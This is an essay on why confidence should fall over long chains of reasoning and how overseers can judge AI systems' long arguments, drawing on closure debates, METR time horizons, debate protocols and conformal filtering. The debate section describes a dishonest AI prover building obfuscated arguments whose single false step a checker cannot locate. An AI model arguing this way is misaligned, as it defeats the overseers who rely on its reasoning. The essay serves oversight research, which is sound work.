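If correctly deducing a claim from a single premise can't make it less probable than the premise, a chain of such deductions shouldn't either, however long it is. The basic model seems to conflict with this principle, called closure under deduction from a single premise, but the principle doesn't apply when any deduction in the chain is wrong.

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume accepted that the rules of mathematics are infallible but pointed out that the people who apply them are not. He thought confidence in a result should depend on how often one has been wrong before and how intricate the question is. He wrote that no mathematician fully trusts a new result immediately after discovering it. John Locke had earlier compared knowledge gained from a long proof to a face reflected from one mirror to the next, with the image getting dimmer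 each time.

Schechter, in *Rational Self-Doubt and the Failure of Closure*, turns these remarks into an argument against closure for single premises:

1. A thinker starts with a justified belief and makes a very long series of simple deductions, each from the result of the one before. All of them are correct.
2. The thinker knows that people make slips, and so should think it likely that there is a mistake somewhere in the series.
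3. The thinker is therefore not justified in believing the final conclusion.
4. If every deduction had passed on its justification in full, the conclusion would be justified. So at least one correct deduction failed to do so.

According to Schechter, each step in a chain of reasoning should slightly lower the thinker's confidence, because the thinker may have misapplied a rule or linked two steps wrongly. Longer chains leave more room for such errors. Hume went further and argued that each check on our reasoning needs its own check, until no confidence remains. Schechter rejects this argument because a check may as easily show that we were too cautious as that we were too confident.

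One could reply that the thinker is justified in believing the conclusion, but not in believing that the belief is justified. Williamson says something similar about knowledge in the preface paradox. Schechter answers with an example from the philosopher Adam Elga. A pilot works out which way to turn, then realises that the plane is high enough that thin air could be affecting her reasoning. Her reasoning is actually unimpaired and her answer is correct. But it would be irresponsible for her to turn the plane without checking, so the doubt seems to affect the answer itself as well as her opinion of her reasoning.

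### Do single premises carry the same risk?

Closure is the principle that we know whatever we competently deduce from what we know. Many philosophers reject it for deductions from several premises, because small risks of error add up, but keep it for deductions from a single premise, where there seems to be nothing to add. Lasonen-Aarnio (2008) replies in *Single Premise Deduction and Risk* that the deduction carries a risk too, which adds to the risk in the premise.

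In her example, a person applying to join a basketball team has to predict her height a week from now to within a one-centimetre band. She correctly believes that she will be about 175.9 cm tall. But she has taken a hormone with a 10% chance of making her grow by at least a centimetre, so her belief is true in only 90% of nearby possibilities. There is also a 10% chance that she will slip when she infers that she belongs in the band from 175 to 176 cm. If knowledge requires a belief to be true in at least 90% of nearby possibilities, the premise and the deduction each just meet this standard, but both go right in only 81%, so she doesn't know the answer even if she gets it right.

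Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that we should either accept both closure principles or reject both. A long chain of deductions can produce the same problem even when the first premise carries no risk, such as a mathematical truth. She suggests that the most obvious repair is to say that deduction gives knowledge only when the combined risk from the premises and the reasoning is small enough.

*In Defence of Single-Premise Closure* replies to both arguments. Against Lasonen-Aarnio, it describes Beth, an excellent logician whose rival has had a chip implanted in her brain that has a 90% chance of making any deduction she attempts go wrong. One morning the chip fails to activate, and Beth reasons as well as ever. Intuitively, she knows her conclusion. She was lucky to reason correctly, but once she had, the truth of her conclusion was no more a matter of luck than the truth of her premise. Similarly,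 someone who happens to overhear that he is about to be fired knows it, although he was lucky to find out.

The paper argues, against Schechter, that a thinker may lose justification between deductions. In one example, Sue makes a deduction, waits ten years, makes another from the result, and continues like this for seventy years. By the end she should doubt her conclusion, but the reason could be that her memory of the earlier steps has faded. She could lose a little justification in the same way even if the steps were a second apart. The paper doesn't rule out that she also loses some in the deductions themselves, and argues only that Schechter hasn't shown it.

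Horowitz (2013), in *Doubt Accumulation and the Epistemic Validity of Logic*, says everyone agrees that people can misapply rules of inference, and that the interesting question about closure is whether the rules preserve justification when people apply them correctly. Horowitz thinks rules with one premise do and rules with several don't.

These replies make a good case for closure as a principle about correct deductions, but they do little to restore confidence in the conclusion of a long chain. The defence of closure even concedes Schechter's point that the thinker should expect a mistake and may therefore lose justification for the conclusion.

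### When someone else does the reasoning

An overseer can't start by assuming that an AI system's deductions are correct, because that is what the overseer needs to find out. Suppose Ivan hears Beth's conclusion but can't tell whether the chip was active. Beth may know that her conclusion is true, but Ivan should think there is only a 10% chance that she reasoned correctly. An overseer who receives a 100-step argument is in Ivan's position, but has to estimate the chance of correct reasoning from the system's record instead of using 10%.

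For the overseer, each step in a chain of reasoning adds the claim that it follows from the previous one. A 100-step chain that starts from a single certain premise therefore depends on 100 further claims. The overseer can rely on the reasoning only by accepting all of them together, which makes the chain a case of conjunction closure. The system itself can't treat the validity of every step as an extra premise, because it would then need another premise to apply that one, and so on without end, a regress Lewis Carroll described in 1895. The overseer avoids this regress because they judge the inferences without having to make them.

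The overseer's doubt is also less puzzling than self-doubt. The philosopher David Lewis compared a method of reasoning that recommends against itself to *Consumer Reports* rating itself below another magazine that reviews the same products. Readers wouldn't know whether to trust the rating. This problem wouldn't arise if a different magazine gave *Consumer Reports* a poor rating.

Fading memory matters less here because a written transcript preserves the early steps. It also preserves any mistakes, so an overseer may still have good reason to doubt the conclusion. Schechter thinks that nobody can guard against every slip, and that people should do as much as their resources reasonably allow. An overseer can do far more than Sue. They can give the system hundreds of problems with known answers, measure how often it goes wrong at each chain length, and test whether the basic model's three assumptions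 hold.

### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues built such a test from a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave language models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Without writing out any reasoning, all but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If it had been 99% reliable at every turn, its chances would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

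To find out why accuracy fell in later turns, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversations so that a chosen share of the models' earlier answers were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, the smaller models did worse than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Much larger models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect with that history. But even these models made more new errors when the history contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and it may occur because models learn in training to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to contain more.

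Self-conditioning violates the independence assumption, but it can't make flawless chains rarer, because a chain that is still flawless has no earlier mistakes to affect it. Instead, chains that have already gone wrong get worse and become harder to rescue. An overseer who multiplies the average accuracies at each turn will also underestimate the share of flawless chains, because some later mistakes occur only in chains that have already failed.

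Qwen3's thinking models, which write out their reasoning before answering, resisted the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. These models were trained partly by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers, and their written reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Deleting the history helped models that don't reason this way, but telling them to check their own work didn't fully solve the problem.

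Sinha and colleagues also tested how many numbers a model could add in a single reply while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 could add at most six without written reasoning. Among the models that reasoned in writing, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the basic model holds, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 10,000 steps. Newer models have replaced all of these, but the results show how much reliability can differ between systems that all seem perfect on a single step.

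### Mistakes that systems don't recover from

Deleting the history prevents old mistakes from causing new ones, but it may also remove the information a system needs to notice that something is wrong. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, studied this problem with a puzzle where two rows of checkers must swap places. They told each model the winning strategy and asked for one move at a time. Every request was a new conversation that showed only the current position, so the model could not go back and correct a bad move.

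Models got most moves right almost every time, but at a few positions they chose wrongly in more than half of their attempts. The puzzle takes 143 moves with 11 checkers on each side, and o4-mini solved it in 14% of runs. Asking it several times for each move and taking a vote raised this to 76%. Voting stopped helping on longer puzzles because the model kept giving the same wrong answer at the hardest positions.

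Pushkin and Abbé did better by having the model plan eight moves ahead whenever its answers disagreed. A bad move sometimes led to a contradiction a few moves later, which gave the model a chance to correct it. With this method, o4-mini solved all the 143-move puzzles and 76% of those with 195 moves. An overseer who used the basic model, knowing only the average reliability per move, would have been too optimistic about the whole puzzle and wouldn't have known which moves to check.

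AI systems that use computers and other tools can see the results of their actions but don't always respond to them. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 attempts by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 at tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and robots. In one type of failure, the computer refuses a command because the AI system lacks permission, but the system fails to detect the refusal and issues more commands that depend on the first.

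As the tasks got longer, planning errors and memory failures, such as forgetting a condition in the instructions, came to cause most failed attempts. A forgotten condition is hard to fit into the basic model, because every later step may be correct in itself while the chain as a whole answers the wrong question. Another language model classified the causes of failure. On a trial set of 40 attempts, its classifications matched those of human experts at least as closely as the experts' classifications matched one another.

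### Half-lives and time horizons

Researchers often can't count the steps in a real task, so they measure its length by how long a skilled person would take. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses this measure to define a model's time horizon. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours is expected to complete half of the tasks that take a human expert two hours, though the model may need much less time.

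A long task, as METR uses the term, corresponds to a chain of dependent steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because different people could work on them at once. Debugging a complicated program can be one long task, because each fix may reveal a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks at the time couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

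The simplest way to get from a 50% horizon to the chance of success at other lengths is the half-life model, which Toby Ord proposed as a starting assumption. It treats a task like a radioactive atom, which is as likely to decay in the next minute as in any other. If the 50% horizon is h, the chance of completing a task of length t is

2^(−t/h)

This is the basic model with minutes in place of steps, so the chance of failure is the same for each minute of a task. Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 27 hours, meaning that it completes half of 27-hour tasks. It would complete a quarter of 54-hour tasks. For a 99% chance of success, a task can last at most about 23.5 minutes, or 1.45% of the horizon.

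Recent data don't fit this well. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the assumption in February 2026, after a new analysis of METR's data added a number k that lets the risk of failure change during a task. The formula becomes

2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is the half-life model. When k is below 1, the risk is highest at the start and then declines. The estimated k was below 1 for every AI system in the analysis and close to 0.6 for most. This table shows what each version implies for a 50% horizon of 27 hours.

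| Chance of success | Task length under the half-life model | Task length if k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 hours | 200 hours |
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 70 minutes |
| 99% | 23.5 minutes | 84 seconds |

If the risk declines during a task, a system does better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, but worse on short ones. For human experts, k was about 0.37. At that value, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would imply a 99% horizon of about one second, too short for any real software task. This suggests that the formula is unreliable so far from the task lengths where most of the data lie.

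The risk of a mistake at each step can decline because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, even if systems don't recover from mistakes or settle into a task. In the earlier example, where half the chains had steps that were 99.9% reliable and half had steps that were 98% reliable, the average risk at the first step was 1.05%. Among chains that are still flawless after 100 steps, the average risk at the next step is only 0.34%. The average falls because most of the less reliable chains have already failed, while the risk per step within each chain stays the same.

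METR's results for GPT-5 fit this explanation. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its 50% horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Its results varied between attempts only on the remaining third. So a 50% success rate across tasks doesn't mean a 50% chance on each task, and retrying a task will often produce the same result.

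We can't tell from the data how long 99% horizons are. METR fits a different curve, also with two adjustable numbers, that matches the data slightly better than the formula with k. According to Ord, the formula with k gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's curve does. Ord slightly prefers the formula with k because it seems more plausible before looking at the data, but considers 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". Even METR's 80% horizons aren't fully independent measurements. METR (2026) explains that the same curve has to fit both ends of the data, so a model's estimated 80% horizon can go down if the model gets better at very hard tasks.

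METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. But an overseer concerned with one kind of work doesn't need the whole curve. If the fund wants 99% reliability on analyses that take a person half an hour, it can test the system on a random sample of them. If the system completes about 300 without a failure, the fund can be 95% confident that the system is at least 99% reliable on that work.

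## Why some long arguments deserve trust all the same

In the basic model, n steps of reliability r are all correct with probability rⁿ. If doubt always grew this way, nobody could trust mathematics. The proof of a simple fact about whole numbers can take thousands of steps when fully spelled out. At 99% reliability per step, a proof of 1,000 steps would be free of mistakes about once in 23,000 attempts. Mathematicians don't claim to be unusually careful, either. *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* (Viteri and DeDeo, 2020) quotes Henri Poincaré, one of the greatest mathematicians, who called himself "absolutely incapable of adding without mistakes".

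Some philosophers and mathematicians conclude that proof has no special authority, because a proof carried out by fallible people may be no more reliable than a method that proves nothing. Hamami (2020), in *Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification in Mathematics*, calls this the reliability argument. A randomised test, for example, doesn't prove that a number is prime, but a number that isn't prime has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing ten rounds. Few long proofs could be that reliable if mistakes mounted up at every step.

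### How mathematicians make proofs robust

Avigad (2020), in *Reliability of mathematical inference*, defends what he calls the standard view, that a proof in a journal is correct if and only if someone could, with enough work, expand it into a formal derivation. Every step in a formal derivation follows from axioms by a fixed rule, so one wrong step means it isn't a derivation. But a published proof can misstate a lemma (an intermediate result used in the proof) and still establish its theorem if readers can easily repair the lemma. Many mathematical mistakes are therefore not fatal, contrary to the basic model.

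Avigad compares proofs to bridges and other engineered structures, which have to work even though their parts are imperfect. Mathematicians limit how much a reader has to check. Someone who knows why every whole number factors into primes in only one way can check the same result for the Gaussian integers (numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1) by looking only at the parts of the proof that differ. Dividing a proof into lemmas also helps, because readers can check each lemma separately and replace a faulty one without changing the rest.

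Mathematicians also try to make errors easy to spot. Avigad recalls a talk in which Jon Borwein showed a computer's negative answer to a long sum that had no negative terms. Borwein considered this a good feature of the program, since people tend to accept wrong answers that look right. For the same reason, mathematicians often state a lemma more generally than they need to, which gives readers more chances to think of a counterexample. Suppose an argument about groups, which are systems where the order of multiplication can matter, uses the rule (ab)ⁿ = aⁿbⁿ. A trained reader will quickly remember a group with six elements in which the rule fails.

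Mathematicians like to prove a result in several ways. They have published more than 200 proofs of one theorem about prime numbers, the law of quadratic reciprocity. Avigad points out that if three independent approaches each have a 25% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is only 1 in 64.

Larvor admires this list but disputes what Avigad infers from it. In *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference* (2022), he points out that the practices help to keep informal proofs sound without reference to formal derivations. A critic who thinks that rigour has nothing to do with formalisation could adopt the whole list. Some of the practices also depend on readers understanding what a proof is about. Larvor's example is a proof that any two potatoes have a closed loop of the same size and shape somewhere on their skins. The proof is to imagine pushing one potato into the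 other, so that the line where the two skins meet is the loop. People could translate this into symbols, but that isn't how they see that it is right.

Larvor also points out that most of Avigad's practices would be good advice for lawyers and historians too, so they can't fully explain why mathematics is so reliable. The pension fund can ask an AI system to divide its analysis of a company's debts into separate results, state each one boldly enough to be tested, and support the important ones in more than one way. That should make mistakes easier to find, but it won't make a forecast of next year's revenue as certain as a theorem.

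### Confidence in a network of claims

Viteri and DeDeo suggest that long proofs convince people because the claims in them form a network rather than a chain. In their model, a simulated reader starts slightly inclined to believe every claim in a proof, then repeatedly revises each belief based on the claims it rests on and the claims that rest on it. A proof that 1 + 1 = 2, for example, does little to reassure anyone about arithmetic but makes the axioms behind it more credible.

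They applied the model to 48 proofs that mathematicians wrote with Coq, a program that checks proofs, and to four texts: Euclid's geometry, Apollonius on conic sections, Spinoza's *Ethics* and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. With a 1% chance of error at each link, the reader was more than 99% confident of the final theorem in most of the Coq proofs. Confidence exceeded 99.9% for Euclid and Apollonius. It was 91% for Spinoza and 94% for Wiles, whose text has fewer links because it doesn't mention every use of a common lemma.

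Confidence rises suddenly once the error rate at each link falls below roughly 10%. Doubt grows with the length of any single path between two claims, but the number of paths can grow just as fast. A plain chain has only one path, so its conclusion doesn't benefit. If the reader trusts inferences from conclusions back to premises much more than deductions, confidence in the theorem can fall, because the axioms then have little influence.

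The model explains why mathematicians feel sure, but not why they are right. Viteri and DeDeo acknowledge that confidence could spread just as quickly through a faulty proof, since its theorem may also have many plausible consequences. They had no collection of faulty proofs to compare with the sound ones. This is a serious gap for anyone judging an AI system, because a good fit between claims is evidence of truth only if false claims would have fitted less well, and language models can easily write claims that fit together.

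### Two routes to one lemma

Having several routes to a result can make it more likely to be true, as well as more convincing. Viteri and DeDeo compare one line of 2k steps with two independent lines of k steps that lead to the same place. If each step has an error chance of ε, the chances of failure are

1 − (1 − ε)²ᵏ for the single line

(1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ)² for the two shorter lines

With ε = 1% and k = 10, the single line fails 18% of the time, while the two short lines fail together 0.9% of the time.

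Suppose the pension fund's analysis relies on the lemma that the company must repay $40 million next year. The AI system gets this figure by adding up the repayments in the loan contracts, a method that goes wrong 1% of the time. It then gets the same figure from a table in the company's accounts, a method that also goes wrong 1% of the time. The lemma can be false only if both methods went wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance of that is 1% × 1% = 0.01%.

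But both routes might convert a loan in euros at the same outdated exchange rate. The next table shows what happens when some of each route's errors come from a cause that makes both routes wrong. The last column applies the same figures to a chain of 100 independent steps, each with two routes.

| Share of each route's errors with a shared cause | Chance that both routes are wrong | Chance that all 100 steps are right |
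|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 99% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 98% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 90% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 60% |
| All | 1% | 37% |

If only a tenth of the errors have a shared cause, the lemma is about 11 times as likely to be wrong as it would be with independent errors. A third route with the same weakness would hardly help, because the shared errors alone leave a 0.1% chance that the lemma is wrong. The second route should therefore use different documents and a different method where possible. If the same model derives the figure again from the same contracts, it may repeat the original mistake.

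Strengthening a single step does little for a long chain. If each of 100 steps is 99% likely to be right, giving one of them a second independent route raises the chance that the whole chain is right only from 36.6% to 37%. An overseer who can add only a few extra routes should use them for the least reliable steps.

### When multiplying makes a conclusion look too doubtful

Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's stages gives the probability that all of them hold, but the conclusion may be true even if some don't. Suppose an AI system argues that a company will default on its debts because five things will happen in turn: it will lose its largest customer, its revenue will fall, its bank will refuse a new loan, nobody will buy its factory, and its shareholders will refuse to put in more money. If each has a probability of 80%, the probability that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about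 33%.

The company could also default for another reason, such as losing a lawsuit. If it has a 20% chance of defaulting when at least one of the five events fails to happen, and is certain to default when all five happen, its total chance of default is

0.33 + 0.67 × 0.2 ≈ 0.46

The 80% figures may be too low as well. Each stage's probability should assume that the earlier stages have happened, and a bank is more likely to refuse a company that has just lost its largest customer. If the first event has a probability of 80% and each of the other four has a probability of 95% given those before it, the chance of all five is about 65%. People who multiply without these corrections can make almost any conclusion look unlikely by dividing the argument for it into enough stages. This mistake is sometimes called the multiple-stage fallacy.

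Breaking a story into stages is still useful, because a detailed story often seems more likely than it is. But multiplying the stages' probabilities gives only the probability of that story, so the overseer also has to ask how else the conclusion could come true.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Mathematicians try to make errors easy to spot, but an argument can also hide its errors almost perfectly. Researchers ran into this problem with AI debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a person judges who is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about a large computer program could work. One system writes the program, and the other claims that a certain part of it gives a wrong result. They narrow their disagreement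 to which version of a software library the program uses, which the judge can look up without understanding the rest of the program.

This works only if the critic can tell where the mistake is. Suppose x is the product of two enormous prime numbers, and a dishonest system claims that x is itself prime. It divides the numbers between 1 and x into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. At least 998 of these claims are true. The critic can run the randomised test for primes and establish with near certainty that x isn't prime, and therefore that at least one of the claims is false. But finding the false claim would mean factoring x, and widely used encryption depends on that being too hard.

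The judge sees a long argument in which nearly every step survives checking, so it looks like a good one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, such arguments arose naturally in experiments on debate that Barnes reported in 2020, so they also occur outside puzzles about prime numbers. A capable critic's failure to find a mistake should reassure an overseer only if the critic would probably have found one if it existed.

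### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a form of debate in which the critic doesn't have to find the mistake:

1. The prover answers a question, and the estimator gives a probability for the answer. The prover earns points to the extent that the estimator agrees.
2. The prover divides its argument into subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for these too.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
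4. They divide that subclaim in the same way, and continue until they reach something that a person can judge directly.

In each round, the prover gains points for correctly saying which way the estimator's probabilities are off, and loses points for getting the direction wrong.

Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimator's figure is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides another error in the same way in the next round, the gap shrinks to one percentage point, so the prover gains almost nothing from an error it can't locate.

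The guarantee has two parts. An honest prover with a suitable argument earns at least a fixed average score on nearly all questions, whatever the estimator does. For any prover, honest or not, some estimator with only moderately more computing power limits the prover's average score to the fixed score multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small margin. A prover that is right on 70% of questions can therefore earn little more than 70% of the fixed score. Developers could use the average score to check whether training has produced a system that answers correctly.

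A suitable argument must consist of subclaims that the prover can answer. It must also be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some fixed number ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that works according to two-thirds of the published studies. Flaws would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to remove the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. But if a conclusion needs all q subclaims, Adams's bound on accumulated error gives ρ = q. The method saves a lot of work compared with checking the whole argument when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims, so it offers little help with a chain in which every step is essential.

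The protocol rejects a true conclusion if the only arguments for it are unstable, because it can't distinguish a sound but unstable argument from an obfuscated one. The estimator's work also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round, so the prover has to divide its argument into a few parts at a time. The guarantee is a theorem about idealised systems, so only experiments can show whether developers can train language models to play these roles well enough.

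The paper itself shows how a mathematical result can survive a mistake. An earlier version had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, three of its authors, found the error and repaired the theorem with a new definition.

### Keeping a step only with the steps it rests on

An overseer who can't find the mistake in a chain of reasoning can still remove the riskiest parts. Split conformal prediction does this using a cut-off set from labelled examples, but it treats claims separately, so it can remove a step that later steps depend on. Rubin-Toles and colleagues show a solution to a problem about a straight line in which such a filter deleted one of two expressions for the slope but kept the next step, which set the two equal. A reader could no longer see where that step came from.

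They therefore use a stricter standard, called coherent factuality. A list of claims meets it if each claim can be deduced from the earlier claims, the question and an agreed body of background knowledge. What counts as background depends on the problem. For example, a solution can normally assume that the square root of 2 is irrational, but not if the problem is to prove it.

Applying the standard involves having a language model draw a deducibility graph, in which arrows run from each claim to the claims that rest on it. A claim's ancestors are the claims that lead to it, directly or through others. A good graph must meet two conditions for any set of claims that includes all its members' ancestors. If the set can be arranged into a sound argument, every order that follows the arrows must also be sound. If the set can't be arranged into a sound argument, adding more claims must not make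 that possible.

This filter sets its cut-off from labelled solutions in the same way as the filter for separate claims, but it scores claims by risk, so a claim that rarely recurs when the model answers again gets a high score. It removes every claim that scores above the cut-off, then adds a new step, removing any claim that depends directly or indirectly on one already removed.

Suppose the system's analysis contains these four claims:

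| Claim | Rests on | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| A. The company owes 30 million euros | Nothing earlier | 0.2 |
| B. That is 33 million dollars | A | 0.6 |
| C. The company has 25 million dollars in cash | Nothing earlier | 0.1 |
| D. The company owes more than it has in cash | B and C | 0.3 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, B fails. D passes on its own score, but the filter deletes it because B is missing, so only A and C remain.

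Rubin-Toles and colleagues also tried averaging each claim's score with the median score of the claims that depend on it. This lowers B's score to 0.45, and all four claims are kept at the same cut-off, though in practice the cut-off would change with the scores. In this version, as in Viteri and DeDeo's model of readers, a credible consequence can support the step it depends on.

The guarantee for separate claims also applies to coherent factuality. As long as the labels are right, its lower limit on the chance of an error-free result holds even if the graphs are poor. The upper limit, which keeps the filter from being much stricter than necessary, also requires that the graphs meet the two conditions and that every unfiltered solution contains a mistake.

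On competition mathematics problems, the new filter kept about 80% of the claims when 90% of solutions had to be correct, and nearly 90% when the requirement was 85%. The older filter, which judges claims one at a time, missed its targets under the stricter standard. The steps the new filter kept were also a better starting point for a second attempt. GPT-4 got 28% of the problems wrong on its first attempt. When it completed solutions that the new filter had cut down to a 5% error rate, it got 10% wrong, compared with 26% when it started from solutions cut by the older filter.

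At a permitted error rate of 10%, however, only 64% of the error-free solutions still contained a correct final answer. An overseer who wants the conclusion often gets a sound partial argument instead. The graphs can also be unreliable. Rubin-Toles and colleagues checked ten graphs from each of two models by hand. All ten of GPT-4o's met the two conditions, but only four from the smaller Llama 3.1 70B did. GPT-4o struggled with long solutions, where an overseer most needs help. People can also disagree about whether one step follows from another.

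Strict error limits also remove a lot of good reasoning. Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026) report in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* that the original scores can force the filter to delete up to 60% of true claims when the permitted error rate is below 10%. During training, they replaced the filter's all-or-nothing decisions with gradual ones so that a simple model could learn scores that would preserve the most true claims. They then used these scores in the original filter, which keeps its guarantee. This preserved up to 141% more true claims on competition mathematics problems and up to 61% more on a mixed set that included reasoning and science questions.

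The mathematics solutions in that study averaged about seven claims. In a 100-step chain whose last step depends on all the others, the filter can keep the conclusion only if it keeps every step, so a single high risk score would remove the conclusion.

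## Checking claims: samples, several checkers and errors that are not random

An overseer who is unsure of a claim can have it checked before accepting or rejecting it. Someone might open the filing, phone the court or redo the sum. Checks take time, so the overseer has to choose which claims to check.

Suppose accepting a true claim gains G, accepting a false one loses L, and a check costs c and always gives the right answer. If the claim has a chance e of being false, the three options yield on average:

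- accept without checking: (1 − e)G − eL
- check, then accept only if true: (1 − e)G − c
- reject: 0

Accepting a claim without checking it is better than checking when eL is less than c. If an error costs 500 and a check costs 2, the overseer should skip the check only if the chance of error is below 2/500, or 0.4%. Checking is better than rejecting when (1 − e)G is more than c. If a true claim is worth 10, a claim that is only 21% likely to be true is worth checking. Without checks, an overseer following the threshold rule would reject every claim less than 98% likely to be true.

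These figures give the following results for the 200-claim report if each of the 160 claims about accounts has a 0.25% chance of being false and each of the 40 claims about lawsuits has a 4% chance.

| Policy | Average result |
|---|---|
| Accept all 200 without checking | 980 |
| Check all 200 | 1,580 |
| Check only the 40 lawsuit claims | 1,700 |

Real checks miss some errors and reject some true claims. If a check catches a share d of false claims and wrongly rejects a share f of true ones, it beats accepting without checking when

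edL > c + (1 − e)fG

The left side is the loss the check prevents, and the right side is the check's cost plus the value of the true claims it rejects. If the check catches 80% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, the cut-off rises from 0.4% to about 0.62%. Across all 200 claims, the check would reject on average 1.6 of the two false ones and 9.9 of the 198 true ones. Most rejected claims would therefore be true, and reviewing them again could recover many of them.

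A claim that was 99% likely to be true is 99.8% likely after passing this check. A hospital that requires 99.99% for a drug dose would need three such checks, and they would have to miss errors independently of one another.

L also grows when other claims depend on the one in question. Suppose the system used one exchange rate to convert 40 loans into dollars. The rate has a 0.25% chance of being wrong, but an error would make 41 claims wrong and bring a loss of 20,500, so the expected loss is about 51. The expected loss for a single lawsuit date with a 4% chance of error is 20. The overseer should check the exchange rate first, although the date is 16 times as likely to be wrong. One check can sometimes cover many steps in a chain of reasoning. For example, if the system calculated a total that the company has also published, the overseer can compare the two.

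### What a sample shows

To use this rule, the overseer needs to know the chance of error, and usually has to estimate it from a random sample. Suppose the overseer checks 300 randomly chosen claims and finds no errors. If 1% of the system's claims were false, this would happen only 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9% of the time. The overseer can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. For a sample of n claims with no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n.

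That isn't enough to stop checking when the cut-off is an error rate of 0.4%, which requires about 750 checked claims without an error. An overseer who starts by checking everything collects this sample without extra work. But a system with a true error rate of 0.25% has only a 15% chance of making no mistakes in 750 claims, so the overseer will usually have to check more.

A sample of this kind provides little evidence about any particular claim. Suppose one claim in a hundred concerns Brazilian labour courts, half of those are false, and all other claims are true. The overall error rate is then 0.5%, and 22% of samples of 300 contain no errors. An overseer who concluded from an error-free sample that the overall error rate is below 1% would be right, but would have only an even chance of being right if they accepted the next labour-court claim. Sampling each important kind of claim separately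 would address this, but it multiplies the number of claims to check.

Once the overseer stops checking everything, the system can get worse without anyone noticing. Suppose the overseer checks one claim in 20 and the error rate jumps from 0.25% to 4%. On average, the system will deliver 500 more claims before a check finds a false one, and about 20 of them will be false. The overseer should also choose the sample after the report arrives. If the supplier knows someone always checks the figures on the first page, it will take special care with them, and their accuracy will be weak evidence that the rest is accurate.

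### How many errors a checker misses

A clean sample may also mean that the checker missed errors. If the person who read the 300 claims notices only half of all errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 2% instead of 1%. So the overseer also has to estimate what share of errors the checker catches.

One way to estimate how many errors a checker catches is to plant some. Suppose an editor adds 20 false claims to a batch and the checker finds 14. The estimated catch rate is 70%, but with so few planted errors the true rate could be from about 46% to 88%. The planted errors also have to resemble the AI system's own. A checker who spots a founding date in the future may still miss a quotation that presents the losing side's argument as the court's ruling. People may also read less carefully when nearly everything they see is correct, so a test with many planted errors could overestimate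 how many they would catch in normal work.

Two people can also estimate how many errors remain, without planting any, by checking the same claims separately. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second reader found half of the errors the first found, so probably found about half of all the errors, which suggests a total of 12 × 10/6 = 20. Together they have found 16, so about four are left. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way.

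The estimate assumes that an error found by one reader is no more likely than any other error to be found by the second. If 20 errors are obvious and another 20 are nearly invisible, both readers may find only the obvious 20, and the formula then implies that no errors are left.

### Three checkers and two steps

Important claims often go to a panel of checkers, who vote. Suppose an AI system argues that a company can repay its debts because $40 million falls due next year (step 1) and the company will have more than that in cash (step 2). The argument is sound only if both steps are right.

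| | Step 1 is right | Step 2 is right | Both are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checker B | Yes | No | No |
| Checker C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

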